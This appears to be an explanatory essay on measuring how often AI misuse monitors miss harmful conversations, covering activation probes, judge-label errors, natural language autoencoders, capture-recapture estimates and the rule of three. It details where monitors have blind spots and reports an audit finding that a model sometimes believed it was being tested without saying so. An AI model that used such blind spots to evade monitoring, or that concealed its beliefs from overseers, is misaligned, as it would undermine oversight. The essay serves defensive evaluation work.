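At either setting, the probe's miss rate for harmful conversations was more than three times as high in deployment data as in synthetic data. A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would have badly underestimated it. More than half of the training conversations came from deployment, so a shortage of realistic training examples does not obviously explain the gap. Real misuse may be subtler, or the judge may label it less reliably.

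### What the judge left out or got wrong

If the judge could not decide on a label, the passage stayed in the conversation as context but was not used for training or testing. This keeps doubtful labels out of the data, but it probably also removes many of the hardest cases, which will still come up in use. Suppose 100 passages are harmful, the judge labels 80 of them, and the probe catches 93% of those 80 but only half of the other 20. Measured recall would be 93%, about 9 points higher than the true recall of 84%.

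The judge's labels, on which the probe was trained, also contained mistakes. In conversations that contained some harm, the probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers inspected these apparent false alarms, many seemed to be harmful passages that the judge had missed.

That inspection could find only errors that the probe did not share. If the judge consistently fails to recognise one kind of attack, the probe learns from the training data to treat it as harmless, and the test counts each miss as a correct answer. The reported recall could be excellent even if the monitor never catches that attack. Human experts could have blind spots too, but they are less likely to share those of a language model. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and harmless security questions in the Gemini study, so its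 error rates on those sets are more trustworthy in this respect.

### Why a new harm needs new data

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* concludes that extending its method to biological weapons would require suitable training data, a clear policy and separate tests. Beam's activations may already contain useful features for biology, but training a probe on cyberattacks wouldn't teach it how to weight them. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests also differs between fields. Reflection's policy permits defensive work such as writing patches, forbids offensive work such as deploying worms, and permits or forbids network scanning depending on its purpose. These rules don't establish which virology questions are acceptable.

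The same problem can arise within a field. Reflection built its synthetic scenarios from two catalogues of known attack techniques, so good results on those scenarios provide little evidence about a technique missing from both catalogues. The probe's accuracy was still rising at a million labelled passages, and nobody could collect that many for a hazard with only a few known cases.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

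A monitor that describes activations in words might not need separate training data for every harm. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, but that its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team is interested in these tools partly because it is concerned that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

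Anthropic published one method of this kind in May. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, V, learns to turn a list of activations h into a written description. The other, R, learns to turn the description back into activations. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, which amounts to reducing

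‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The method requires no labels. If a property affects the activations and V can express it in words, mentioning it can improve the reconstruction, so a description may reveal a property nobody thought to look for. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported this finding with other methods.

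These tools would still inherit a missing feature. V has only the activations to work from, so its description cannot contain more information about a hazard than they do:

I(Y; V(h)) ≤ I(Y; h)

for any property Y. An entangled feature is less of an obstacle, because V is a large nonlinear network and could in principle recognise combinations that defeat a linear probe.

V's description may omit a property even when the activations represent it. If the activations represent an ordinary topic at strength 10 and a hazard at strength 1, in directions at right angles, a description that omits the hazard can still account for 99% of their squared length (100 of 101). The training objective therefore rewards V little for mentioning faint features, much as a sparse autoencoder's objective rewards it little for learning rare ones. V has one advantage over a sparse autoencoder: it can describe a rare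 concept by combining words it already has, so it does not need to reserve an entry for each one.

However, those words come from the model itself. If a developer had removed virology from the training data, V would initially lack that knowledge too, and might describe a dangerous request only as unfamiliar technical text. Descriptions can also be wrong, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not explicitly train V to produce faithful ones. The monitor must also determine which descriptions should trigger an alarm. If a language model does this from written instructions, a developer could add a new hazard by editing the instructions, but would still need known examples to measure how many cases the monitor misses.

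### Misses that nobody counts

Deployment gives developers good evidence about a monitor's false alarms, cost and delay. If staff review the flags, it also shows what share of them are correct. It does not show recall, the share of real cases that the monitor flags, because developers seldom review unflagged cases.

Random checks are an inefficient way to find these misses. Suppose that 10 million conversations include 1,000 hazards, and that a monitor catches 600 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The 400 missed hazards would be among about 9.9 million unflagged conversations, or one in 25,000. Reviewers who read 10,000 random unflagged conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none of them. To find ten, they would have to read about 250,000 on average, which would take more than 20,000 hours at five minutes each.

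A developer can narrow the search by running another detector on the same traffic. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one detector finds n₁ hazards, an independent detector finds n₂, and m appear in both sets, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose there are 200 hazards and both detectors are blind to 100 of them. Among the rest, one detector finds 60, the other finds 50, and 30 appear in both sets. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, half the true number, because the hazards in the shared blind spot have no effect on the calculation. Two probes on the same frozen features are therefore a poor choice for this check. A better choice is to combine a probe with human reports or with a different model that reads the text.

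Recorded incidents are another source of evidence. OpenAI describes testing its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and auditing current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are realistic, but somebody had to notice each one for it to be recorded, so they are probably easier to detect than incidents that nobody noticed.

### The rule of three

Tests on known hazards can put a limit on the miss rate, but that limit is often weaker than it looks. If a monitor misses a share q of hazards, the probability that it catches all of n independent examples is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, solves

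(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A monitor that catches all of 300 known hazards therefore probably has a miss rate below about 1%. A single miss would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the monitor would have to catch all of 3,000 examples. With only 20 examples, a perfect result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%.

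The same rule applies to audits of unflagged traffic. If reviewers read 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations above and find no hazards, the true rate could still be three in 10,000, which would mean almost 3,000 missed hazards.

The examples also have to be independent. If 300 test prompts are paraphrases of ten attacks, they are closer to ten examples than to 300, and ten successes are compatible with a miss rate of about 26%. The limit also applies only to hazards like those in the test. If a monitor misses 1% of familiar attacks and every attack of a new kind, and new attacks make up 5% of the total, its overall miss rate is about 6%, however many familiar attacks the developer tests.

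### What developers would have to publish

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) states that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects rare hazards, because common hazards can dominate the average.

The most useful disclosure would be a table with one row for each kind of hazard. Each row would list the number of independent test cases, the number missed at the threshold in use, and the false-positive rate on harmless cases from the same field. The table should also show who or what labelled the cases, and how many the developer left out because the labels were uncertain. Human experts should label a sample of cases, including ones that the model judge labelled harmless, without seeing the judge's labels.

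The developer could also report how well the monitor detects each kind of hazard when trained without examples of it, and how well an oracle probe and a specialist model do on the same cases. Reports on real traffic should include how many unflagged cases reviewers examined, how they chose them, and how many hazards they found. The developer should update all these results when it changes the underlying model, since a probe that worked on one model's activations may not work on another's.

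A monitor cannot catch anything in traffic it does not process, even if its recall is excellent. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) therefore separate the claim that a developer's internal monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models from the claim that those monitors would detect a model acting outside the developer's control. Outsiders would need evidence for both claims.

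Some of this information, including examples of dangerous requests and private conversations, would be too sensitive to publish. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the company to test its claims. These evaluators could choose hazards the developer had not used in training, run cases of them through the live monitor, and publish how many cases they tested and how many the monitor missed, without releasing the cases.
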